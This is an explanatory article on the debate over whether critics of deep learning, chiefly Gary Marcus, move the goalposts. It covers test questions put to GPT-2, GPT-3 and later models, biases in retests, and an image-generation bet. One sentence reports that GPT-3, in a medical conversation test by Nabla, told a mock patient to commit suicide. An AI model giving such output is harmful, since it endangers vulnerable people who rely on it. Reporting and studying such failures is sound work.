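# Goalpost-moving accusations against deep learning critics, and the critics' replies

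## What the accusation says and who is involved

Deep learning is the method behind almost all current artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers, most prominently the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argue that deep learning alone will not produce reliable or general intelligence. They cite simple tasks that AI systems fail. Later systems have often passed those tasks, and the critics have mostly kept their conclusion and offered new tasks. Their opponents call this moving the goalposts. The critics reply that the tasks were examples of a wider problem that remains, and that AI's promoters change their own claims.

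The best-known version of the accusation comes from Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, a blog post about the image generator DALL-E. Alexander described the argument over AI as a cycle:

1. Someone releases a new AI system and shows it doing impressive things.
2. A critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that the system fails at trivial tasks. The critic argues that these tasks require true intelligence and that the system only matches patterns.
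3. Some months or years later, a bigger pattern-matcher does the tasks.
4. The critics find slightly harder tasks that the bigger system fails, and argue that these are the ones that require true intelligence.

The cycle then repeats. As evidence, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 questions that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed, and it answered most correctly. He had also just bet a reader that image generators would improve in the same way.

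Alexander stressed that this cycle does not prove Marcus wrong. He gave the example of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. If someone upgraded it so that it no longer said "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, a sceptic could still fairly say that it had nothing like human intelligence. He argued that if language models do lack some essential quality, Marcus's examples had not identified it, because newer models kept getting them right.

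Several people appear repeatedly in these disputes:

- Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic, an approach that researchers call neurosymbolic AI.
- Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the book *Rebooting AI* (2019) with Marcus and devised many of the tests that commentators credit to Marcus alone.
- Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex.
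- Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at the AI company OpenAI until 2024, has a bet with Marcus about what AI will be able to do.
- Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, publishes dated predictions and grades them each year.
- Oliver Habryka runs the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in advanced AI.

"Critic" here means someone who argues that deep learning alone will not be enough. "Booster" means someone who expects present methods to keep improving towards general intelligence. Some boosters fear that outcome.

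### How the systems work

Deep learning trains artificial neural networks with many layers. Each layer contains simple units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes a number to the next layer. During training, a program runs many examples through the network, measures the errors in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, without anyone writing rules for the task itself.

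A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Given some words, it produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. The GPT and Claude models are LLMs.

Scaling means improving a model by increasing its number of weights, or parameters, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In his follow-up post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander gave round figures of 1 billion parameters for GPT-2, 100 billion for GPT-3 and 100 trillion for the human brain, though he called the brain estimate irresponsible. On these figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and could reason noticeably better. Alexander did not see how this progression showed that a still larger network would fail. He was close to 50-50 on whether simple pattern recognition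 grows into an understanding of the world as networks grow.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but put this down mainly to larger stores of data about how people string words together. In his view, the systems still had no internal model of how the world works.

Contamination also makes test results less reliable. It happens when test questions, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. LLMs train on a large share of the public web, so a question that a critic publishes this year may be in next year's training data. A model may then answer correctly from memory rather than ability. Companies often keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually cannot check. Contamination is a good reason for a critic to replace old questions with new ones of the same kind, but not to make them harder.

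### A strict definition of goalpost-moving

People often use the phrase for any new objection that follows a success. That is too loose, because a critic can raise a new objection without having promised to accept anything. In the strict sense, a critic moves the goalposts only if all of the following are true:

- the critic said in advance that a system which passes a certain test has a certain ability;
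- a system passed the test;
- the critic still denies that the system has the ability, and asks for a different test;
- the critic does not acknowledge the change.

The last condition is there because people may reasonably change their minds about a test. Someone who says "I thought this would settle the matter, and I was wrong" has admitted a mistake, and readers can take that mistake into account when the person proposes another test.

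Critics can also be wrong about what current systems do, which is a factual error whether or not they have moved the goalposts. A LessWrong post from February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, accuses Marcus of this kind of error.

### Three uses of a test item

Knowing why a critic offered a test item helps show whether they stated a criterion in advance. A critic can offer an item as evidence that an ability is missing, as a sample from a class of problems, or as a sufficient condition, meaning that anything that passes has the ability.

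Suppose a teacher asks a pupil for 7 × 8 and the pupil answers 54. The teacher takes this as evidence that the pupil does not know her times tables. A week later the pupil answers 56. The teacher no longer has that evidence, but can fairly ask for 6 × 9 before agreeing that the pupil knows her tables, since one right answer shows very little.

A teacher might pick ten sums at random to estimate how much of the times tables a pupil knows. If the pupil then memorizes those ten answers, the teacher should obviously pick ten more. But the teacher has to accept what the new sums show, and if the pupil keeps getting new ones right, the teacher must drop the claim that the pupil doesn't know the tables.

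Now suppose the teacher had told the pupil, "Get these ten right and I will agree that you know your tables." She gets them right, and the teacher asks for ten more. The teacher has broken a promise. Asking for new sums was acceptable in the earlier case because the teacher had promised nothing.

Alexander's cycle depends on this last reading. If a task *requires* true intelligence, then anything that can do the task must have true intelligence. A critic who says a task requires true intelligence has stated a sufficient condition for it, perhaps without noticing, and cannot dismiss a system that later does the task.

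Marcus says that his questions were samples of general kinds of failure. He and Davis had grouped their questions for GPT-3 under six headings: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and individuals, and non sequiturs. Marcus wrote that it mattered whether these kinds of failure kept appearing, not whether a particular question still caused one. "The overall goalposts have remained the same," he added, saying that they were all in *Rebooting AI*, which went to press before he and Davis had heard of GPT-2. The passage about GPT-2 that Alexander quotes is closer to this account than to the cycle. In it, Marcus argues from the model's failures that researchers should consider investing in other approaches, and he does not name a task that would change his mind.

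Marcus offered to bet that, with a day's unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many reasoning failures. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Since both expected critics to keep finding failures, new ones could not settle their disagreement, but a falling failure rate might. Alexander asked why, if one model could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and the next 40%, some later model should not reach 100%. Marcus had already agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly. He wrote that he could retire if LLMs ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world. The weak point of his defence is that he gave no score that would show this.

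A critic who never names a sufficient test cannot move the goalposts in the strict sense, but there may then be no result that could count against the critic's position. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) describes this problem in the debate about whether AI systems have inner experiences, where objections that are each reasonable can combine into a position that no evidence could change. According to the paper, legitimate sceptics welcome attempts to specify what would count as evidence, and change their views when that evidence appears.

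### A test that critics set and then withdrew

Davis did once help to propose a sufficient test. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) offered an alternative to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which credits a machine with thinking if an interrogator cannot tell it from a person after a long conversation. The 2012 test used ambiguous pronouns instead. Given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the system has to say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The researchers expected that statistics about words would be of little help, and that a system would need knowledge of the world to get close to a human score.

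The strong form of their claim is that anything that answers correctly is very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred a weaker form, that it is very probably behaving in a way we would take as a sign of thinking in a person.

The best system at a 2016 competition scored 58%. By November 2019, a system built on a language model had scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 questions, close to what human volunteers score. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) argued that solving these sentences is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence. Marcus, who had not been an author in 2012, was a coauthor. The paper cited earlier research suggesting that flaws in the questions and leakage from training data had inflated the scores, and noted that models that chose the right answer often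 could not pick the right explanation for it.

This meets every condition for goalpost-moving except the last. Kocijan and colleagues said openly that the assumptions linking the test to common sense and to intelligence had "turned out to be false". They also quoted a February 2011 email to Davis in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The 2012 paper had given them a possible excuse, since it described systems that rely on statistics alone as outside the spirit of the test, though it also said that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". Kocijan and colleagues instead called it a mistake to have assumed that resolving pronouns requires common sense.

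The group now doubted that any large set of short, similar questions could test common sense. They suggested longer tasks with free-form answers, which they acknowledged are harder to grade. Such a test might be harder to pass with tricks, but people could more easily dispute which systems had passed.

### The AI effect and the case of chess

The complaint is older than deep learning. People have long observed that once a machine can do something, others stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. This is called the AI effect, and it is often summarized as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Rodney Brooks similarly remarked in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to see it as "just computation".

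The AI effect can occur without anyone moving the goalposts, because it is a change of opinion across a field or a society. The people who once said that chess required intelligence need not be the people who were unimpressed when a computer won. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, partly blames the AI effect for the view that passing the Turing test, as language models now can, teaches us nothing about AI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, go further and treat scepticism as dogma when it always predicts that AI will fail just beyond its latest success.

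The prediction about chess comes from a named person, Hofstadter, who guessed in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that there would never be chess programs that could beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might answer an invitation to play with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

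*Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which Davis wrote before that defeat, when Kasparov had won an earlier match, called the prediction thoroughly disproved because a narrow program could already beat almost anyone. Davis then argued that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak, and Davis took this power of abstraction to be Hofstadter's real subject. He added that the point would stand even if a later program won. Because he said this beforehand, he did not move the goalposts when a program later did win. But he counted Kasparov's victory as evidence for the idea while ruling out a defeat as evidence against it, so the match is poor support for the idea whatever its result.

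In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter responded to Deep Blue with "so what?" He granted that the program played very good chess, but said it revealed nothing about how people play.

### Two questions about AI

Hofstadter's answer makes sense if the aim is to understand minds, but much less if the aim is to build a machine that wins. The psychologist Steven Pinker drew this distinction in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (June 2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that Aaronson published. Pinker began by asking whether critics who keep exposing new blunders in new models are moving the goalposts, and answered that it depends on the question. Cognitive scientists ask whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, while engineers ask whether enlarging deep learning models is the way to build better, humanlike AI. An aeroplane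 flies without working like a bird, and an AI system could likewise match human performance by other means.

On the scientific question, Pinker saw the Marcus–Davis tests as probes of a hypothesis. Scientists devise more sensitive tests as they learn more, rather than keeping a single benchmark for ever. Blunders are also not the only evidence. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, which Pinker equated to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after about three years. A later model that made no silly mistakes would leave that difference unexplained.

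This is a sound defence of changing the tests, but it covers only the scientific question. A claim about what engineers will be able to build is a forecast that performance can refute. Pinker himself made this sort of claim when he wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, which he blamed on the model's lack of any way to represent intentions. People now use language models for both tasks.

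Pinker doubted that the engineering question had a clear meaning when put in terms of "general intelligence". Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition, but thought one example was enough: a machine that says whatever Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. If that machine would clearly count as superintelligent, he argued, then whether anyone can build it is an engineering question. He expected much more clarity by the end of the decade, as people saw whether larger models learned to reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves and produce original mathematical proofs. Pinker replied that speeding up Einstein only postponed defining intelligence.

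Marcus makes claims of both kinds, sometimes in the same paragraph. His claim that LLMs have no model of the world is about how they work, while his claim that he and Davis can break any of them within a day is about performance. Better scores count directly against the second claim but less clearly against the first, because Marcus can attribute the improvement to more training text.

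## The question lists put to GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors

### Marcus's questions to GPT-2

Marcus published his questions to GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020). Most were unfinished sentences that an adult could easily complete. GPT-2 completed some of them well. It gave Greek as the fluent language of a speaker who grew up in Athens, and suitable languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai.

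GPT-2 answered other questions badly. It gave five as the total in Marcus's prompt about two trophies on a table and one more being added, and 24 as the number of cookies when four plates held one each. It completed a prompt about a speaker from Hamburg with fluent English, and one about a speaker from Mykonos with fluent Creole. Marcus noted that the answers varied wildly from one trial to the next. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had introduced a month earlier.

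Marcus connected these failures to an old argument about the mind. Empiricists such as John Locke thought people learn almost everything from experience, while nativists think people start with built-in ideas of objects, space, time and cause. GPT-2 had almost nothing built in, so Marcus treated it as a test of Locke's theory and concluded that "so far it has failed". He also rejected a claim by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would understand language. Marcus argued that understanding a story means keeping track of what has happened in it, and that GPT-2 could not do this.

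In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), Marcus called instead for a hybrid system that reasons with stored knowledge and is built around cognitive models, meaning internal representations of the world.

### The list for GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not give Marcus and Davis access to it. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their questions in August. Marcus and Davis published one example of each of six classes of failure in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Marcus's 2022 reply to Alexander used the same classes, except that it had "practical" reasoning in place of "psychological".

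In one example, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds his suit trousers stained but his expensive bathing suit clean, and GPT-3's continuation had him wear the bathing suit to court. In a third, someone has left their clothes at the dry cleaner's and not picked them up. Asked where the clothes are, GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

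Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 had ended the juice story with the drinker's death because phrases about death often follow sentences like the ones in the question. They wrote that an intelligent agent would have worked out whether the mixture was safe. They concluded that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit", and that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2.

Marcus and Davis (2020) put the full results online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The 157 tests came from about 80 distinct questions, because Summers-Stay had run most questions twice, at different settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Marcus and Davis graded 71 answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

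They also called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. If the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the question and kept no record of it. They strongly discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress. The list is therefore good evidence that GPT-3 made certain kinds of mistake, but it cannot show how often GPT-3 made them on ordinary questions.

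### Alexander's retest

In June 2022 Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the six examples from the magazine article and nine of the sentences that GPT-2 had failed. He published the results in *My Bet*.

Alexander marked five of the nine GPT-2 sentences right, two doubtful and two wrong, for a score of between five and seven out of nine. The model now correctly answered that there were three trophies and four cookies, and that the speaker from Hamburg spoke German. But it also answered that keys left in a pub were in the speaker's purse, and that a broken bottle still held a third of a litre of water. One of the doubtful answers was that a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, was fluent in Spanish, which Alexander found reasonable because Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English.

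He gave the model 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 examples. It lost half a point on one example because it recognized that a bathing suit is not normal court dress but then suggested how a lawyer might justify wearing one.

Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each original, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's questions to the training data, and found no sign that it had. When he reworded the question about the keys, which the model had failed, as a plain question and answer, the model got it right. Marcus and Davis had objected to this kind of rewording in MIT Technology Review two years earlier. They had found that GPT-3 could answer the grape juice question when it was recast as multiple choice, but pointed out that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Even if a successful rewording shows that a model can find the answer, people may not be able to rely on it to do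 so.

Alexander attributed the improvement to size, but OpenAI had also trained the newer version, InstructGPT, on examples labelled by about 40 contractors. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, quoted OpenAI's description of InstructGPT and treated this training as people cleaning up the model's answers by hand. That goes too far, because training on examples also changes how a model answers other questions. Even so, Alexander's retest could not separate the effect of size from that of the extra training.

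### Why retesting only the failures is misleading

Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions that the older models got wrong, so he could find improvement but not deterioration.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and it gets 50 out of 100 questions wrong. A year later, a tester puts those 50 questions to the same model, unchanged. It gets about 25 right, and the tester reports that the model has fixed half its failures. If the tester had also repeated the 50 questions the model got right the first time, it would have got about 25 of those wrong, and its total score would still be about 50.

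The size of this effect depends on how much a model's answers vary. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question could correct a failure only if the model itself changed. GPT-3's answers did vary, and the full 2020 list shows that the old GPT-3 had already passed two of Alexander's six questions at the other temperature setting, though the magazine printed only the failures. One question asks how to get a table into a room when the table is wider than the doorway. The printed answer involved sawing a door in half, but at the other setting GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart. The other question is about stirring lemonade with a cigarette.

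Some of the improvement could be due to chance. GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of the 2020 tests. If an unchanged GPT-3 had a 45% chance on each of Alexander's six questions, it would get at least four right about a quarter of the time. That figure is probably too high, since questions a model has already failed tend to be harder than average, but six questions are still too few to show much. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the improvement on the GPT-2 questions. At GPT-2's benchmark score of 20.6%, an unchanged model would get five or more out of nine right only about 2% of the time.

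Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran the whole list, using 80 questions and one temperature setting. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, failures fell from 45% to 40%, and flawed answers stayed at 10%. They found that the newer model gave fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes, but also that it got worse in places. In one question, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

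The table compares the results for Alexander's six questions.

| Question | GPT-3 in 2020 | Newer GPT-3, graded by Alexander | Newer GPT-3, graded by Davis and Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | Failed at both settings | Right | Flawed |
| Table wider than the doorway | Failed at one setting, passed at the other | Right | Success |
| Lawyer with a bathing suit | Failed | Half right | Failure |
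| Choosing a present for Jack | Failed | Wrong | Failure |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | Failed | Right | Success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Failed at one setting, passed at the other | Right | Success |

The two sides gave the same grades on four of the six questions. They reached different conclusions mainly because Davis and Marcus also repeated the questions that GPT-3 had passed.

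The full rerun was the fairer test, but it also had weaknesses. Davis and Marcus were using the list to measure progress, which they had told others not to do. They also graded the answers themselves, and strictly. In one question, a diner with a bowl of soup but no spoon tries using a fork. They counted GPT-3's 2020 answer, that this was impossible and the diner couldn't eat the soup, as a success. They counted its 2022 answer, which suggested using a straw or asking the waiter for a spoon, as a failure. The improvement of five percentage points was only four questions, so grading a few answers differently could have doubled it or erased it.

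When critics publish only failures, readers will overestimate how often a model fails, just as readers of Alexander's retest could overestimate how much it had improved. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, called another set of results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He had left out about ten correct answers to variations on one story, though he said the failures he posted represented most of his experiments.

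### The reply about general kinds of failure

Marcus replied that kinds of failure matter more than particular questions. He pointed out that he and Davis had tried only about 150 prompts, using someone else's access, so he did not expect every example to hold up. But he thought their six kinds of failure had held up, and that other researchers had found similar ones. For instance, when the company Nabla tested GPT-3 on medical conversations, the model told a mock patient to commit suicide.

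He also described what happened after researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores. Davis got a wrong answer with this method on his first try, when he asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born.

There is good evidence that Marcus's standards did not simply follow the latest model. Besides *Rebooting AI* (2019), he could point to the questions themselves. He had asked GPT-2 the dry cleaner question before he and Davis asked GPT-3, so in that case they had not moved to a harder task. The question about Jack's present comes from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis.

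Marcus named no score that would refute him, so a kind of failure "remains" as long as anyone can find one more example of it, however rare the examples become. He also expected that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs of text instead of one. That would be a harder test, but he said in advance that it might be needed.

### GPT-4 and the bet that Alexander declined

Marcus's offer to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 within a day had the same problem. To win, they would have needed "lots of examples" of failures in areas such as physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Marcus left the exact terms to be negotiated.

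Alexander was right to decline. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly, two people who try 1,000 questions in a day will still find about ten failures and could win the bet against a very reliable system. The offer also assumed that GPT-4 would have basically the same architecture as GPT-3, with more data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that the model was a Transformer, the same general type of network as GPT-3, but kept its size, detailed design and training data secret, so outsiders could not have checked whether the condition held.

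That month a LessWrong user gave GPT-4 the 15 questions from Alexander's post and reported the results in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. The user asked for short answers, and GPT-4 got all 15 right. This retest also used only old failures, but the bias cannot explain the result, because a model with a 50% chance on each question would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts.

Contamination is a more serious possibility, since the questions had been online for years. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had included them in GPT-4's training data. Another reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence against memorization. Despite this uncertainty, the result counts against Pinker, who doubted in 2022 that each larger model would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the one before.

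A commenter on the post also suggested a better test of Marcus's reply. If some classes of problem will stay hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that new models keep failing. Marcus and Davis already had a list they could have developed into one. But *Reports on Informal Experiments*, which covers Davis's tests up to July 2025, lists no rerun of the commonsense questions after June 2022, though he did repeat other tests, including some on image generators.

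In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus accepted that GPT-4 was "clearly better" than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He called the improvement quantitative rather than qualitative, and argued that GPT-4 had not solved the core problems of truthfulness and reliability.

### Alexander's forecasts

Instead of taking the bet, Alexander published five forecasts of his own in 2022:

- Before 2030, someone will release a deep learning language model that is significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's own admission (97%).
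- Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. It might, for example, beat a ten-year-old child on questions like Marcus's (66%).
- When a system arrives that most people agree is AGI, it will descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning that produced GPT-3 (90%).
- That will be true, and the system will also not depend on a paradigm shift in which people deliberately add the neurosymbolic methods that Marcus recommends (66%).
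- The system will need no further paradigm shifts at all, apart from the minimum required for abilities such as sensing, acting and handling longer texts (40%).

Only the first two predictions have a deadline. The first has very probably come true, since Marcus called GPT-4 "clearly better" nine months later. This is only weak evidence about who was right, because Marcus had also accepted that GPT-4 might make fewer absurd mistakes.

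The second forecast is more useful because a continuing stream of silly errors would count against it. Alexander had already tried Marcus's questions on one five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with GPT-3's 63%.

### What current models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on questions of roughly this kind. The Google researchers wanted tasks that people find easy and that would make a model look absurd if it failed. They wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Marcus and Davis used AI Dungeon in a similar way, but Kelly and colleagues also removed questions that fewer than three out of four people solved, and tested mostly models that came out after they finished collecting the questions.

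The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants, which might change the names or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated two main scores:

- *Single-try accuracy* is the share of all answers that were right.
- *Consistency* is the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four questions four times, making 16 answers in all.

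Consistency is a demanding measure. The chance that four randomly chosen attempts at a question are all right is 1 if the model got all six attempts right, 1/3 if it got five right, and 1/15 if it got four right. The researchers multiply these figures for the four questions in a family, so one mistake in 24 answers cuts the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

| Model or group | Single-try accuracy | Consistency |
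|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| People (original questions only) | 90.8% | Not measured |

In both pairs of models in the table, the later version was more accurate and more consistent, which supports Alexander's expectation that failure rates would keep falling. The researchers gave every model the whole exam, so the comparison avoids the bias that Davis found in Alexander's retest. They also kept 432 of the questions private, which makes contamination less likely.

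The exam also supports Marcus's concern about reliability. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argued that people confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. A single score can hide a weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three.

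In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false assumption, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. These mistakes resemble the grape juice answer that Marcus and Davis described in 2020, which they explained as the model following a common pattern instead of reasoning about the specific case.

But about 73% of the remaining errors came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging where they were, whereas the 2020 questions were all text. On text-only families, the nine best models had consistency scores between 83% and 97%. On the families that tested reasoning and language, the closest to the old list, the best score was 88.9%, equivalent to 16 families out of 18. A critic could argue that the visual errors and the old text errors both come from the lack of a model of the world, but that would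 need evidence, because a system might reason well about a scene and still see it badly.

The exam does not show that the models are less reliable than people. Each person answered each question only once, and nobody tested people on the variants. If people made mistakes at random 9.2% of the time, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. This calculation illustrates how strict the standard is, but it does not estimate human consistency, because real mistakes are not spread so evenly. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to expose weaknesses, so the models probably fail less often in everyday use.

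People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on images, while the models did the reverse. This fits Marcus's view that the models do not think as people do, but we cannot tell from it whether they have a model of the world.

The exam also does not show that size alone brought the improvement. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues turned this off for one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, its consistency fell from 44.7% to 8.0%.

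Judged by Alexander's example, his second forecast has probably come true early. The best models beat the adults on single tries, and ten-year-olds would be unlikely to do better than adults. It is less clear whether the models make "few or no embarrassing errors". GPT-6.2 Astra answered wrongly in 2.2% of attempts at questions chosen because failing them is embarrassing, and Alexander did not say how many errors would count as few.

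## The five-picture bet of 2022 to 2025

Alexander and Marcus never agreed on a bet in 2022, but Alexander made one about AI-generated pictures with a reader of his blog. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into images but was poor at compositionality, meaning combining the parts of a scene as the description specifies. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the shapes and colours but mixed up their positions.

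Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and he expected them to "go away with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. Vitor argued that systems like DALL-E 2 could not grasp meanings that require an internal model of the world, and that language models had the same weakness. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," Vitor wrote, meaning it would be as hard as building general AI. Vitor offered to bet on it. Alexander reprinted their exchange three years later in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

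They agreed that on 1 June 2025 Alexander would choose the best image generator then available and give it five prompts:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat that is wearing a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
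5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

The generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, on at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If the two bettors disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

DALL-E 2 passed none of the five prompts. Most of them include an unusual detail, such as lipstick on a fox rather than a person, and DALL-E 2 often put the lipstick on the astronaut instead.

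### An early claim of victory

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. He gave results for four image generators. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed no prompts, Google's Parti passed two, and Google's Imagen passed three: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Parti got a third prompt right on its eleventh try, which Alexander did not count.

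He was less strict about what the pictures showed. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so he asked for robots instead. He admitted that the farmer, which had a little hat, was only "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", but accepted it because using robots had made the prompt harder.

Many readers objected. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had ten of its workers grade the images. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on the llama, partly because some thought the bell was a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

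Surge AI also asked 20 workers to compare Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's. The workers slightly preferred DALL-E 2's on the farmer prompt, which Alexander had counted as a pass for Imagen even though he had scored DALL-E 2 at zero.

Surge AI concluded that the bet should continue, and Alexander withdrew his claim. Chen and his colleagues called themselves AI optimists and expected models to get the prompts right soon, so this correction did not come from critics of deep learning.

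Alexander's mistake was nearly the opposite of goalpost-moving. The agreed test required every detail to be right, and he relaxed it when a model came close. But he was open about the changes, and wrote that he did not want to claim Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality".

Vitor found out about the announcement from the hundreds of comments under it. In a 2025 comment on Astral Codex Ten, he complained that Alexander had not checked with him first, and had later apologized to several famous people but not to him. Vitor also denied ever agreeing to the robots. In his 2025 post, Alexander says the two of them did agree, but in 2022 he had called the robots a "not-in-the-original-bet demand", which supports Vitor.

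### From one prompt to five

Forecasters also expected a quick win. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% community forecast that a model would win to Chen's satisfaction during 2023, but none did.

Chen (2024) reported the next round of grading in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Five workers judged ten images per prompt from each generator. Midjourney got all 50 images wrong, while DALL-E 3 passed two prompts and came close on the fox prompt.

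Chen checked two borderline fox pictures by showing them to people who had not seen the prompt and asking for a description. For one picture, they described a fox floating in front of the astronaut, not in the astronaut's arms. For the other, one person saw a cherry in the fox's mouth and another saw its tongue, but neither mentioned lipstick.

Google's Imagen 3 did better in late 2024. One user claimed it had passed in September but did not publish the pictures, so Alexander graded a set from December himself and gave it three out of five. That would have been enough to win, but he could not reach Chen for confirmation and let the bet run.

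On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to GPT-4o, which got all five pictures right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 (graded by Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (graded by Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (graded by Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (graded by Alexander and Gwern) |
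|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with a key | Fail | Fail (0 of 10 images right) | Fail | Pass |
| Cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass (9 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Llama with a bell | Split vote | Fail (0 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Fox in lipstick | Fail | Fail (0 of 10) | Fail | Pass |
| Farmer with a basketball | Fail | Pass (2 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
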